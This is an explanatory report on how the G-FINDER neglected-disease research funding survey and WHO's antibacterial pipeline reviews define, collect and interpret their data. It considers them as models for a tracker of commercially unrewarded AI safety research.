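# Tracking underfunded research: G-FINDER, the WHO antibacterial pipeline reviews and a comparable tracker for AI safety

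## What the two health trackers measure and why they were set up

G-FINDER is a yearly survey of what governments, charities and companies spend on developing medicines, vaccines, diagnostic tests and similar products for neglected diseases, which mostly affect people in poorer countries and offer drug companies little prospect of sales. Every year or so, the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews the antibacterial medicines in development and judges how many are new in a way that would help against drug-resistant infections. Both trackers exist because important medical research can be underfunded when nobody stands to profit from it. Some people suspect that research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has the same problem, so the two trackers are worth studying as models for a similar one in AI safety.

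### Research that does not pay

A company deciding whether to develop a medicine weighs the likely cost, including the cost of failed attempts, against the sales it expects if one succeeds. The benefit to society includes the illness and death the medicine would prevent, regardless of who pays. Some research would therefore be worth its cost to society, but companies don't fund it because expected sales are too small. Economists use "market failure" for a wide range of problems, but here it means only this one.

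Blackflies spread the parasite that causes river blindness, for example, mostly in poor rural areas of Africa, and the people who catch it can rarely pay for a new drug. Medicines Development for Global Health, a non-profit company, developed the drug moxidectin against the disease with a WHO research programme and now distributes it. Devpolicy's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) reports that more than 110,000 people in Ghana and 10,000 in Angola received the drug in the past year. It also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 1,000 new chemical entities since 2008, of which 13 were for neglected diseases, malaria or tuberculosis. The article argues for an endowment to finance such non-profits, so it is hardly neutral, and a low count of approvals does not show how many more would have been worth their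 cost.

Antibiotics fail in the market for another reason. Many of the patients are in well-funded hospitals where somebody would pay for a new antibiotic, but its maker sells little because a course of treatment is short and doctors reserve the drug for infections that older drugs no longer cure. They hold it back because every use gives bacteria a chance to become resistant.

Regulatory approval does not guarantee that an antibiotic will be widely available. Plazomicin is authorised, but WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) predicts that an old plan to study it in children will probably never be carried out, because the drug's availability worldwide is limited. WHO does not explain the scarcity there, so the case does not prove that poor sales were to blame. The behaviour of companies is better evidence of commercial problems. AMR.Solutions'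 *WHO 2019 Review of the Preclinical and Clinical Antibacterial Pipeline* (2020), a summary on a specialist website, reported that large pharmaceutical companies were continuing to leave the field. By 2025, 90% of the companies doing early-stage antibacterial work had fewer than 50 employees, according to WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* page.

Whether the missing research would be worth its cost is a separate question, and most estimates come from people who want more of it. Policy Cures Research, then the operator of G-FINDER, calculated that every dollar spent on neglected-disease research returned $405 in health and economic benefits, according to a press release reprinted as News Ghana's *Investment in R&D for neglected diseases delivers an outstanding societal return*. More than 70% of the modelled benefit was still to come, before 2040, and some of it depended on products that did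 not yet exist. Even if the estimate were forty times too high, the research would still return about $10 for every dollar spent. But the estimate is an average over several decades of work, so it is weak evidence of what the next dollar would achieve.

### Where G-FINDER came from

Before 2008, a funder usually had no source for how much the world spent on research into a given neglected disease. Separate groups ran yearly surveys for HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis, and another had surveyed malaria research once, but they used different methods and covered different donors. *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (Moran, Guzman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Gates Foundation addressed this by commissioning the George Institute for International Health to carry out five yearly surveys using a single method. The team collected its first data, on spending in 2007, between July and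 September 2008.

Policy Cures' *G-FINDER* page says that Policy Cures developed the survey in 2007, whereas the 2009 paper credits the George Institute. Both could be right if the team moved from the institute to Policy Cures, though neither source mentions a handover. The people running the survey became a separate organisation, Policy Cures Research, in September 2016. It took its present name, Impact Global Health, in October 2024, according to a member profile from a global-health coalition, GHTC's *Impact Global Health*. The survey's seventeenth yearly report, Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), covers spending in 2023.

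The Gates Foundation has funded the G-FINDER survey throughout. One grant, which the foundation lists as *Impact Global Health Limited* (2022), comes to $5.8 million over 37 months, or about $1.9 million a year. Its stated purpose is wider than G-FINDER, so the amount roughly indicates what an organisation of this type needs, not what the survey costs. The foundation is also one of the largest funders whose spending the survey counts. In 2007, it and the US National Institutes of Health together supplied 59.5% of the total. The survey's sponsor is therefore also one of its main subjects, although nothing in the published method suggests that this distorts the figures.

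G-FINDER counts only money that has reached the recipient, not money that has been promised, as Policy Cures Research's *Introduction to the G-FINDER project* explains. The survey includes a disease or product only if expert advisers agree that no commercial market exists to stimulate company research, so it excludes drugs for pneumonia. Because the advisers judge whether the market has failed before any funding is counted, G-FINDER's totals cannot be used to confirm that it has.

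### Where the WHO reviews came from

WHO started in 2017 with a list of priority pathogens, the bacteria for which the world most needs new treatments. That September it launched a review of the antibacterial medicines then in human trials. WHO (2017) reported a serious lack of new antibiotics and found that most of the drugs in trials were modifications of existing classes and would be only short-term solutions. Each later review has assessed the pipeline at the time in a similar way, using four tests of whether a drug is really new.

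In 2019 WHO added a review of preclinical work, meaning work that had not yet reached human trials. The oldest edition it lists is from November of that year. WHO describes both the clinical and preclinical reviews as annual, but by its own count the 2025 edition was only the seventh clinical review in nine calendar years, and the fifth preclinical one. The previous edition was labelled 2023 and came out in June 2024. Because the gap between editions is not always twelve months, anyone plotting the results over time has to check the cut-off dates. The European Commission's health emergency authority paid for the 2025 edition.

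### From money to need

The purpose of all this research is to reduce illness and death. That takes four steps: funders spend money, developers work on candidates, regulators approve products, and those products meet the need. A candidate is a product in development that no regulator has yet approved, and the pipeline is all the candidates for a given need, sorted by stage.

The first stage of drug development, preclinical work, covers everything before human trials, mainly finding a compound and testing it in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 tests whether the drug is safe, and at what dose, in a small group of people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works in patients. Phase 3 tests it in a much larger group, usually against the existing treatment or a placebo. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, then reviews the results and decides whether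 the company may sell the drug. Candidates drop out at every stage. Gallagher (2017) reported that WHO put the average time from phase 1 to approval at seven years for antibacterials, not counting preclinical work. Spending and approvals in the same year therefore relate to different generations of products, so dividing one by the other gives a meaningless number.

The two trackers watch different parts of the chain.

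| Link | G-FINDER | WHO antibacterial reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Yes, every year since 2007 | No |
| Candidates in development | A recent addition, in the report on 2023 spending | Yes, preclinical and clinical |
| Products approved | In a companion database | Yes, from July 2017 |
| Need met | No | No |

The two trackers also cover mostly different diseases. Tuberculosis is the clearest overlap. Impact Global Health put research spending on it at $806 million in 2023, and WHO found 18 tuberculosis medicines in clinical development in February 2025. The spending figure also includes vaccines and diagnostic tests, which WHO's count leaves out.

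Readers have to look elsewhere for the last link, the effect on people's health. According to WHO's 2026 report on neglected tropical diseases, summarized in allAfrica's *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action* (2026), 1.41 billion people needed treatment or other interventions in 2024, 36% fewer than in 2010. Regulators approved new medicines for river blindness and sleeping sickness during that period. But old drugs and mosquito control also reduce the number of people needing treatment, and WHO's list of neglected diseases differs from G-FINDER's. How much of the improvement came from the research that G-FINDER counts is unknown.

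### When low spending is too low

Underinvestment means spending below a stated benchmark. The benchmark might be a target agreed by governments, the estimated cost of developing the products patients need, or the level at which another dollar would no longer pay for itself. Spending on the same disease can fall short of one benchmark but meet another. Without a benchmark, a fall in total spending is not enough to show underinvestment.

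Research funding fell for HIV/AIDS and rose for tuberculosis in 2023, but neither change shows whether the disease had enough money. HIV research spending dropped by $143 million, to the lowest level that Impact Global Health has recorded. Part of the drop came from companies, which halved their spending on HIV vaccines after a late-stage candidate failed in two trials and its development stopped. Ending spending on a vaccine that does not work may well be the right decision, though it is still a setback for patients. The spending figure alone does not show whether funding fell for a good reason or because the disease was neglected.

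Funding for tuberculosis research rose 9% in 2023 to $806 million, its second-highest total ever. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) notes that countries agreed at the United Nations in September 2023 on a target of $5 billion a year, more than six times that amount. TB Alliance develops tuberculosis drugs and would gain from a larger budget, and most of the 2023 money was probably committed before the target existed. Still, an argument for underinvestment needs this kind of comparison, between a figure for spending and a figure from another source for what spending should be.

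Counts of candidates need the same care, because they fall when drugs are approved as well as when development stops. WHO's clinical total fell from 97 in the 2023 review to 90 in 2025. Ten candidates had dropped out of development, and another four left because regulators approved them.

From the start, Moran and colleagues declined to say how much research funding would be "enough", and thought that working it out would take at least as much effort as the survey itself. Anyone who cites G-FINDER as proof that the world spends too little is using a benchmark from elsewhere and should name it.

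### Why the comparison with AI safety is interesting

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, and to detect and contain the cases where they do not. Much of this research is also commercially useful because it improves products. A company that sells an AI assistant loses customers if the assistant ignores instructions or makes things up, so it has a business reason to study those faults.

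Developers have less commercial reason to fund other research, such as ways to control systems far more capable than any on sale, or tests that would most likely show that a profitable launch should be delayed. The benefit would go largely to people who are not the developer's customers, and rivals could copy the published method for free. Work is commercially unrewarded when no developer has a sufficient product reason to pay for it. Such work resembles the antibiotic more than the river blindness drug. The people a bad AI accident would hurt may have plenty of money, but there is nothing for them to buy, much as nobody pays the maker of a reserve antibiotic for the security of having it available.

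Developers may fund the safety work that improves their products and neglect the rest. If so, a single total for "AI safety spending" could look adequate and keep growing while the neglected work remained underfunded. To avoid the same problem with HIV, G-FINDER left out most spending on HIV drugs, because research for patients in rich countries would have obscured the small sums spent on the needs of poor countries.

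This may be wrong, because developers also respond to their staff, to regulators and to the fear of being blamed for a disaster. Any of these could lead them to fund research that doesn't help them sell anything. An accident or a new law can also make unrewarded work a business necessity within months, so which research counts as unrewarded will change over time. A tracker would show whether the claim is right, provided that it could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded research.

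An AI safety tracker would lack the shared definitions that medicine has. WHO can count phase 2 candidates in Japan and Russia together because the whole industry uses the same stages, and a regulator's decision marks the end. AI safety research has no agreed stages, and no regulator approves safety techniques for use the way drug regulators approve drugs. The tracker could still count the money going in, at least in principle, but its builders would have to decide for themselves what counts as a candidate and what counts as a finished product.

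## How the G-FINDER survey defines, collects and checks spending

G-FINDER's scope is its set of written rules for which research counts towards its spending totals. When the project began, health organisations disagreed about which diseases were neglected, and for many diseases nobody had settled which new products patients needed. The team therefore listed every disease that a major health body or publication had called neglected, along with the possible products for each. An advisory committee of 17 experts reviewed the list and, according to Moran and colleagues, kept 30 diseases and 127 combinations of disease and product type.

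### The three-part filter

Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023) lists the committee's three tests. A disease passes the burden test if it falls disproportionately on people in low- and middle-income countries. It passes the need test if no product exists for it, or if patients need better or additional ones. It passes the market test if sales would be too small to attract commercial research.

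A disease that fails any one test is out. The committee then applies the same tests to each type of product for the remaining diseases, because companies may see a market for one product against a disease and none for another. Where the answer is mixed, the committee marks the combination as restricted, and only research aimed specifically at poorer countries counts. The rules of April 2023 gave these results for four disease areas:

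| Disease | Drugs | Vaccines | Diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| HIV/AIDS | Restricted | Counted | Counted |
| Dengue | Counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Pneumococcal pneumonia and meningitis | Not counted | Restricted | Counted |

G-FINDER counts all vaccine research for tuberculosis but none for dengue, where a commercial market has emerged. Research on a new vaccine against the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, counts only if the vaccine suits infants under two, protects against the strains common in poorer countries and works at least as well as the approved vaccines of its type. If the vaccine also covers strains from rich countries, funders may report only the costs specific to poorer countries, such as the cost of a trial held there. For vaccines against the meningococcus, another cause of meningitis,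 the rules also require the developer to aim for a price of less than one US dollar a dose.

Moran and colleagues consulted for four months to settle the details of the restrictions, which affect what the figures mean. For 2007, G-FINDER recorded less than $1 million for HIV drugs out of $1.08 billion for all HIV research. The drug figure covered only work such as children's formulations and fixed-dose combinations for poorer countries, so quoting it without the definition will badly mislead people.

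None of the three tests has a numerical threshold. The rules don't specify how large a market must be to count as "sufficient", so the result depends on the committee's judgement. The team consults outside specialists when committee members cannot agree.

Restrictions can also exclude research that the survey is meant to capture. Until 2021, G-FINDER counted hepatitis C vaccine research only under restrictions intended to keep out commercial work for rich countries. Policy Cures Research then found that these restrictions excluded almost all early-stage vaccine research, presumably because a laboratory at that stage cannot yet say which countries its vaccine is for. Early-stage research made up nearly all of the pipeline and hardly any of it was commercial, so Policy Cures Research dropped the restrictions. A mistake like this makes spending appear low for years and then jump when the rule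 changes.

G-FINDER applies a cruder version of the market test to research that could serve many diseases, such as work on adjuvants, the substances that strengthen the immune response to a vaccine. The research must aim at cheaper or better products for poorer countries, and a public, charitable or non-profit body must carry it out. The same experiment in a company's laboratory counts only if it belongs to a specific product already in scope.

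### What the survey leaves out

G-FINDER covers product development, from basic research to safety studies of newly approved drugs. It leaves out research on health systems, the delivery of health programmes, advocacy, routine disease surveillance, community education and general training. Policy Cures accepts that much of this work is extremely important and excludes it only because it does not produce new tools. The survey also excludes painkillers and nutritional supplements, because nobody could separate the spending meant for poorer countries from the rest.

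Applying many of the exclusions takes fine judgement. The survey counts the cost of refurbishing a hospital wing if the hospital needs it for a particular drug trial, but not the cost of improving a country's research facilities in general. It counts a mathematical model of how a disease spreads if researchers use it to design a trial, but not if it belongs to a routine surveillance programme. It also excludes reviews of the state of product development, so the cost of G-FINDER itself seems not to count.

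Because of these exclusions, a funder can appear to cut its support when it has only moved money. If a government stopped funding malaria vaccine research and spent the same amount on giving children existing malaria vaccines, G-FINDER would record a fall, although the government's total spending on malaria had not changed. That is the right result for a survey of product research, but a headline reporting a fall in "malaria funding" would mislead readers.

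The exclusions also help explain why G-FINDER's totals for HIV and tuberculosis differ from those in specialist surveys. Other surveys may include advocacy, training and operational studies, or treat grants that cover several diseases differently, and some do not adjust for inflation. Policy Cures works with some of the other survey groups to spare funders duplicate requests and to explain large differences. Two figures for the same disease and year can both be correct, but a chart that used G-FINDER for one year and another survey for the next would show a change partly caused by different definitions.

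### When the scope changes

The committee reviews the scope every year. The 2023 survey added yaws, a bacterial infection that mainly affects the skin and bones, but only for research on new rapid tests and on where the disease occurs and whom it harms. The same survey dropped giardiasis, an intestinal infection. G-FINDER had only ever counted research on diagnostic tests for giardiasis, to fill a gap that experts identified in 2008. By 2023 several tests were available, so giardiasis no longer met the need criterion.

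The G-FINDER team removed dengue vaccines under the market test when it collected data on 2013 spending, because it judged that companies now had a commercial reason to develop them. It also deleted the spending from earlier years to avoid a false drop in the trend. As a result, the current totals omit what funders spent on such a product before it became profitable.

Additions are harder to handle because the team may have no earlier data. It began counting leprosy vaccines in 2019 because research and funding had increased. That was a reasonable time to start, but it makes earlier activity in the field look lower than it was. In 2017, the team added a category for mosquito control and similar work against several diseases at once. It later filled in a total for 2016, which it thinks is probably too low.

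Impact Global Health warns that some of the apparent growth in spending since much earlier years may come from the survey's wider scope. Readers can avoid this problem by comparing only the products that counted in both years. Policy Cures Research's *G-FINDER health area and product inclusions over time*, a table on the project's data website, shows which products these are.

### Collecting the grants

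In the survey's first year, the team sent it to 551 organisations in 43 countries. The team later extended the list to more than 900 in about 60 countries, including research institutes and companies as well as funders. Earlier surveys had found that 12 funders supplied 88% of the money for malaria research, and the shares for HIV and tuberculosis were similar. The team therefore actively sought responses from 110 organisations and left the others to answer if they wished. Of the 25 it considered most important, 23 supplied figures for 2007.

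This is a sensible way to get an accurate global total with a small staff. It works less well for an obscure disease, where a funder too small to pursue may supply most of the money.

Each organisation enters its grants one at a time. For every grant it selects from fixed lists the disease, the type of product and the stage of research, and then adds:

- the name of the funder or recipient
- a short description of the work
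- its own reference number for the grant
- the amount paid or received in the financial year

A foundation that paid a laboratory $2 million for a malaria drug trial, for example, would select malaria, drugs and clinical development. Collecting grants individually is slow, but it lets the team check each one against the scope and total them in different ways. If funders sent only a yearly total for malaria, nobody could tell what it included.

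G-FINDER counts only disbursements, meaning money actually paid, not money promised. If a foundation reported a grant last year and has promised more money for it, but pays nothing this year, Policy Cures Research has it enter the grant at $0. This rule makes the totals more reliable, because promises can change, but it also makes them uneven from year to year. If a foundation pays $30 million at the start of a three-year project, G-FINDER records $30 million in the first year and nothing in the next two, though the laboratory may be spending $10 million a year.

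Policy Cures considers the effect of such time lags minimal because most of its reports look at trends over long periods. This reasoning does not apply to a one-year change in funding for a disease that receives little money, where a single early payment could account for the entire change.

Some funding is not tied to a single disease. A donor may give general support to an organisation that works on several diseases, without knowing how it will divide the money. The team records this as core funding, and puts grants that fit nowhere else in an "unspecified" category. In 2021, 16% of recorded funding went to work on more than one disease, according to Policy Cures Research's report on that year's spending. The totals for individual diseases are therefore somewhat too low. If a donor replaces a grant for sleeping sickness drugs with general support for the same organisation, recorded spending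 on sleeping sickness falls even if the research does not change.

### Very large funders and intermediaries

A few funders make so many relevant grants that the online form is impractical, so the team searches public databases for their grants instead. It does this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US Department of Defense and the European Commission, among others. In 2019 it began extracting grants by the National Natural Science Foundation of China from a Chinese-language database. All these grants go through the same checks as the rest.

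With this method, a change in a database can look like a change in spending. When the team collected the 2007 data, NIH was reorganising its information systems and could supply only 68% of its total as raw grant data. The team filtered the rest from public records, and from the following year it used databases with a different structure. Many more organisations also joined the survey that year. Policy Cures therefore advises caution about any apparent shift between 2007 and 2008, which makes the first year difficult to use as a baseline.

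Much of the money passes through intermediaries, organisations that receive research money and pass it on. Suppose a foundation gives an intermediary $10 million, and the intermediary pays $8 million of it to laboratories. Adding up every grant would give $18 million, although only $10 million entered the system. G-FINDER's reports count the $10 million and leave out the onward payments. Intermediaries report both what they received and what they paid out, if possible with a reference linking the two, so that the team can trace the money. Users of the data website can choose to see the onward payments, but adding them to the published totals would count the same money twice.

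### What companies report

Companies usually pay for research in their own laboratories, so they have no grants to enter. They fill in a separate form with the number of staff working on each programme, the cost of employing them and direct costs, such as screening compounds or making a batch of a drug. The form converts staff time to full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working year. Suppose 20 scientists each spend half the year on a malaria drug. Their time adds up to 10 FTEs, which cost $1.5 million at $150,000 per FTE. If the company also spends $800,000 on materials and tests, it reports $2.3 million.

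Companies must leave out general overheads and the cost of capital, which is roughly what the money could have earned in another investment. They must also leave out in-kind contributions, which are non-cash help such as training scientists or giving outsiders access to the company's compounds. Policy Cures Research excludes all of these because they are hard to value or assign to a disease. The rule stops companies from inflating their contribution with figures that are impossible to check, but it understates what the research costs them. Grants to universities commonly include some money for overheads, so a dollar of company spending is not quite comparable to a dollar of grant money.

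The larger problem in the first year was that some companies did not answer. Wyeth and Merck supplied no data for 2007, and Sanofi-Aventis reported its spending on drug research but not on vaccine research. Moran and colleagues did not estimate the missing spending, so it counted as zero. By the survey of 2021 spending, both Merck and Sanofi were on the list of participants. When a company that large joins, the recorded total for companies can rise even if nobody does more research.

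### Checking the entries

The team first checks that each grant falls within the scope. Software then compares what funders say they paid with what recipients say they received, and staff review the results grant by grant. If a foundation reports paying a laboratory $5 million but the laboratory reports receiving $4 million, the team contacts both. When the discrepancy had a harmless explanation, such as financial years ending in different months, the first survey kept the funder's figure. The team collected data on 2007 spending for ten weeks, then spent three months cleaning it and examined more than 3,000 of the 5,116 entries by hand.

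Matching catches wrong amounts and grants that one side forgot, but not grants that neither side reported. It is also less useful for catching a wrong category that the funder and recipient both chose. The team corrects errors in old figures when it finds them. The corrections appear immediately on the data website, so its figures may differ from those in the printed report for the same year.

Company spending is harder to verify because when a company pays its own scientists, no separate recipient reports a matching figure. The team instead compares each company's entries with what it knows of the company's research programmes and with the costs that other companies report. If one company's clinical staff appear to cost far more than other companies' staff, the team asks why and corrects the figure. These checks should catch an implausible salary or a missing programme, but they would probably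 miss a company that claimed a few too many scientists at a normal salary.

The team names participants but publishes company spending only as combined totals for large multinationals and for smaller firms, so outsiders cannot check the company figures. Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* reports from G-FINDER data that company spending fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024. A reader cannot tell from the total whether most companies made small cuts or one company nearly stopped spending. The team probably has to keep individual amounts confidential to get companies to take part, and combining the amounts protects companies only if enough of them report.

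### Inflation and exchange rates

The team converts all amounts to US dollars at the average exchange rate for the year and adjusts them for inflation with consumer price indices. The adjustment can reverse a trend. In 2023, spending rose by a little under 4% before adjusting for inflation, but Impact Global Health calculated that it fell slightly afterwards. Consumer price indices are an imperfect guide because laboratory costs may rise faster or slower than the price of food and rent.

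Each new report restates past spending in the latest year's prices, so figures from different editions are not directly comparable. Policy Cures Research's report on 2021 put that year's spending on tuberculosis research at $723 million. Impact Global Health later gave $806 million for 2023 and described it as just above the 2021 level. Comparing the two figures gives growth of 11%, most of which is probably inflation, though corrections to old entries may have contributed.

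The survey's adjustments do not fully eliminate the artificial effects of inflation and exchange rates, although Policy Cures says they do. Suppose a British charity gives a British laboratory £10 million two years running, while the pound falls from $1.40 to $1.26. Ignoring inflation, the recorded grant drops from $14 million to $12.6 million, although the laboratory can employ just as many people. This happened on a larger scale in 2021, when most currencies lost value against the dollar. Policy Cures Research estimated that exchange rates and inflation together accounted for about $28 million of that year's $44 million fall in recorded funding.

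### Adjusting for who answered

Totals also move when organisations join the survey or fail to answer. The team therefore calculates a participation-adjusted change, which is the change in spending among only those organisations that reported in both years. A made-up example shows the difference:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Funder A | 60 | 58 |
| Funder B | 40 | 39 |
| Newcomer | No report | 4 |
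| Headline total | 100 | 101 |
| Funders that reported in both years | 100 | 97 |

The headline total rises by 1%, while the participation-adjusted figure falls by 3%. Which is more accurate depends on whether the newcomer was already funding research in the first year. If it spent 4 that year but did not answer the survey, true spending fell from 104 to 101, or by about 3%. If it only started funding research in the second year, the 1% rise is correct and the adjusted figure leaves out new money. Policy Cures lists both cases among the reasons why participation changes. Similarly, a funder that disappears from the data may have stopped spending or only stopped answering the survey.

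The 2021 data lacked two Indian public funders that had supplied nearly $64 million the year before. The headline total fell by $44 million (1.1%), but the fall was less than $10 million (0.2%) after adjusting for changes in participation. Gaps in participation, currency effects and inflation add up to more than the whole headline fall, so some other spending presumably rose. In 2023 participation increased slightly, so the adjustment enlarged the fall from $29 million to $70 million.

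Missing data that hardly affects the global total can remove most of the recorded spending on a disease that receives little funding. The two Indian funders had supplied 98% of the money recorded in 2020 for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals. Without them, the recorded total for 2021 was about $30,000, and Policy Cures Research declined to analyse the change. For leprosy, where the two funders had supplied 36%, it relied on the participation-adjusted figure.

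Policy Cures Research's table *Organisation participation* lists who took part in each year, which helps users find gaps like these. But it covers only organisations that already appear in the data. A funder the team has never heard of is missing from the headline total, the adjusted figure and the table.

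## What G-FINDER's totals show and how they can mislead

The organisations in the survey spent $4.17 billion on neglected-disease research in 2023. That was almost the same as in 2022, but nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak and almost $150 million below the average of the previous ten years, according to Impact Global Health. Two-thirds of the money went to HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The six least funded diseases, among them scabies and yaws, received $6.2 million between them, or about 0.15% of the total. (Impact Global Health prints 0.015%, apparently through a misplaced decimal point.)

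Spending on neglected disease research fell by nearly $97 million, or about 2%, in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row. The figure comes from PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026), a policy brief that draws on an event the health non-profit held with Impact Global Health. The brief also reports that spending on all global health research dropped from $14.3 billion in 2021 to just over $8 billion in 2024. Most of that drop came from the end of emergency COVID-19 spending, so quoting it for neglected diseases would greatly exaggerate the fall in their funding.

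### Who pays

Governments supplied $2,622 million in 2023, or 63% of the total, their lowest share on record. Philanthropic funders gave $929 million, 83% of it from the Gates Foundation, and companies spent $619 million. NIH spent more than twice as much as all other public funders combined.

| Funder | Spending in 2023 | Share of total | Change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $1,827 million | 44% | −$76 million |
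| Gates Foundation | $775 million | 19% | +$125 million |
| Companies | $619 million | 15% | −$52 million |
| Everyone else | about $950 million | 23% | about −$26 million |

NIH, the Gates Foundation and companies together supplied about 77% of the money. That figure overstates how concentrated the funding is, because "companies" covers many separate firms. But NIH and the Gates Foundation alone supplied 62%. Their combined share was almost as large in 2007, so the field has relied on the same two funders since the survey began. *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* (Edwards, 2017) reported the survey team's concern that this reliance put the field at risk. Publishing the figures every year has evidently not been enough to bring in other funders of that size.

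The total for 2023 was nearly stable largely because the Gates Foundation increased its spending. Without that increase, the total would have fallen by about $154 million, or nearly 4%. About half of the increase went to tuberculosis, much of it for a late-stage trial of a single vaccine, M72.

Dollar totals are also a poor measure of how much each country gives relative to its means. In 2023 the US government spent $7.07 on this research for every $100,000 of national income, the UK $2.61 (down from $6.90 in 2020) and India $2.46. In absolute terms, India's government spent slightly more than the UK's that year, $89 million against $88 million.

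### When a large funder cuts back

If NIH cut its spending on neglected diseases by a fifth, about $365 million would disappear. To replace it, the Gates Foundation would have to increase its spending by nearly half, or all the funders in the last row of the table would have to increase theirs by 38%.

The replacement money would probably also pay for different research. NIH's spending on dengue has fallen by $50 million since 2016, while companies have spent far more, and the dengue total recovered to $113 million in 2023, its second-highest level. But companies mostly pay for drug development. NIH had paid for much of the basic research that might lead to later drugs, and spending on basic research fell by two-thirds over the same period.

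Britain is an example of a large funder actually leaving. Its Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office cut its research funding from $140 million in 2020 to $42 million in 2023, with nearly all of the cut in the first year. The office had been by far the largest funder of research that covers several kinetoplastid diseases (parasitic infections such as sleeping sickness) together. Spending on that research has fallen by more than 70% since 2017, to a record low. The large cut does not explain the whole fall, because the office had begun to reduce this funding before 2020, but no other funder filled the gap.

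Funding is even more concentrated for some individual diseases. In 2023, NIH supplied more than 95% of the money for histoplasmosis, a fungal infection. Even for malaria, the number of funders giving at least $10 million a year fell from 15 in 2018 to 10 in 2023.

Relying on a few donors can leave treatment programmes vulnerable to sudden cuts. According to WHO's 2026 report on neglected tropical diseases, as summarized by allAfrica (2026), a small number of donors supplied almost 80% of aid for these programmes between 2018 and 2024, and their abrupt cuts disrupted mass treatment and disease surveillance. Similar cuts could do more lasting damage to research, because a trial that stops halfway may produce no usable result.

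### Changes in the figures that are not changes in research

A fall in G-FINDER's total doesn't necessarily mean that funders decided to give less, because the total is adjusted for inflation. Inflation turned a small rise into a small fall in 2023 and had a much larger effect in 2022, when the total dropped by about $350 million. Impact Global Health attributes the vast majority of that drop to inflation. Laboratories could buy less with the money, but funders had withdrawn far less than $350 million. They had mostly failed to raise their grants in line with prices.

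Payment schedules can also make annual totals rise and fall. Japan's government pays into the GHIT Fund, a Japanese fund for global health research, on a two-year cycle. It paid $21 million in 2021, just over $5 million in 2022 and $24 million in 2023. As a result, Japan's total funding appeared to quadruple in 2023. Averaging each pair of neighbouring years gives about $13 million and then $14.5 million, which describes Japan's support for the fund much better.

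Australia's foreign ministry gave nothing in 2023, after $11 million in 2021 and $2.6 million in 2022. It was between funding rounds, and the next round will distribute $75 million from 2024 to 2028. Someone who knew only the yearly figures would have concluded that the ministry had stopped funding this research.

More complete data can raise G-FINDER's totals even when spending hasn't increased. Recorded spending by Brazil's public funders rose by $2.5 million (21%) in 2023, mostly because the survey collected their data more completely. South Africa's fell by $2.3 million (29%), a real cut by the third-largest funder among low- and middle-income countries, after India and Brazil. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the combined total for low- and middle-income countries other than India looked stable.

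Spending can also drop out of the survey when a product passes to a company that does not report to G-FINDER. Recorded company funding for vaccines against *Shigella*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, nearly disappeared in 2023 because a candidate had passed to such companies, though development may well have continued at the same pace. New participants can make spending appear to grow. Reported spending by small companies rose by a fifth in 2023, but among those that reported in both years it fell by nearly half.

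A category's total can fall because spending has moved to another category. Funding for research on several diarrhoeal diseases at once has been falling for years, and Impact Global Health thinks part of the fall may be a sign of progress. As a vaccine advances, its developers aim it at a particular microbe, and the survey then counts the spending under that microbe.

Missing numbers are also easy to misread. Our World in Data's *Global research and development funding for trachoma* (2026) charts G-FINDER data on an eye infection that can cause blindness. Impact Global Health recorded no spending on trachoma in 2023, but the chart's line stops in 2022 instead of continuing to zero, so it looks as if later data had not arrived. A tracker should store zero spending and unreported spending as different values.

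### Success, failure and neglect

Even when none of these explanations applies, a fall in spending may be good or bad news. Spending on vaccines for bacterial pneumonia and meningitis dropped from $136 million in 2013 to less than $20 million in 2023. New vaccines against both diseases had come into use by then, and deaths from meningitis fell from 4.66 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 2.71 in 2021. Impact Global Health considers it sensible to spend less on a problem that has shrunk so much.

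Spending on HIV vaccines has fallen by nearly a quarter of a billion dollars since 2018, mostly because several candidates did badly in late-stage trials and developers went back to early research, which costs less. Some of the fall may instead reflect progress, because long-acting injections now prevent infection and make a vaccine less urgent.

Trachoma looks more like neglect. Its research funding averaged $2.6 million a year in the decade before 2021 and then fell to nothing. No new vaccine had reached the market, but the candidate in human trials had not failed, and a phase 1 trial suggested that it might protect people. A European Commission project had supplied most of the money, and nobody replaced it when it ended. Still, antibiotics and surgery already exist for trachoma, and the spending figures cannot rule out that funders decided these were enough.

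Timing helps to tell these cases apart. Funding for microbicides, products such as gels and vaginal rings that protect against HIV, has fallen by more than 90% since 2008. Most of the decline came before WHO recommended the first one, a ring, in 2021, so the ring's success cannot have caused it. Some funders moved money to products that combine contraception with protection from infection, but these received far too little to account for a fall of more than $200 million a year.

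These explanations are plausible, but Impact Global Health found them after seeing the figures, and with dozens of diseases and products, there is nearly always some event that could explain a change. Spending also falls when a trial ends, whatever the result. Companies spent 96% less on pneumonia vaccines in 2023, after a large trial in infants had ended with good results, but they would probably have spent less after bad results too.

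Funding for one disease may rise at the expense of others. Spending on tuberculosis vaccines reached a record $154 million in 2023 because of the trial of a new vaccine, M72. Over two years, the trial's main backers, the Gates Foundation and the British charity Wellcome, reduced their combined spending on everything except tuberculosis. Impact Global Health puts the chance that M72 works less well than the existing vaccine at roughly 30%. Whether funding the trial was wise depends partly on what other diseases would have gained from the money, which the tuberculosis total doesn't measure.

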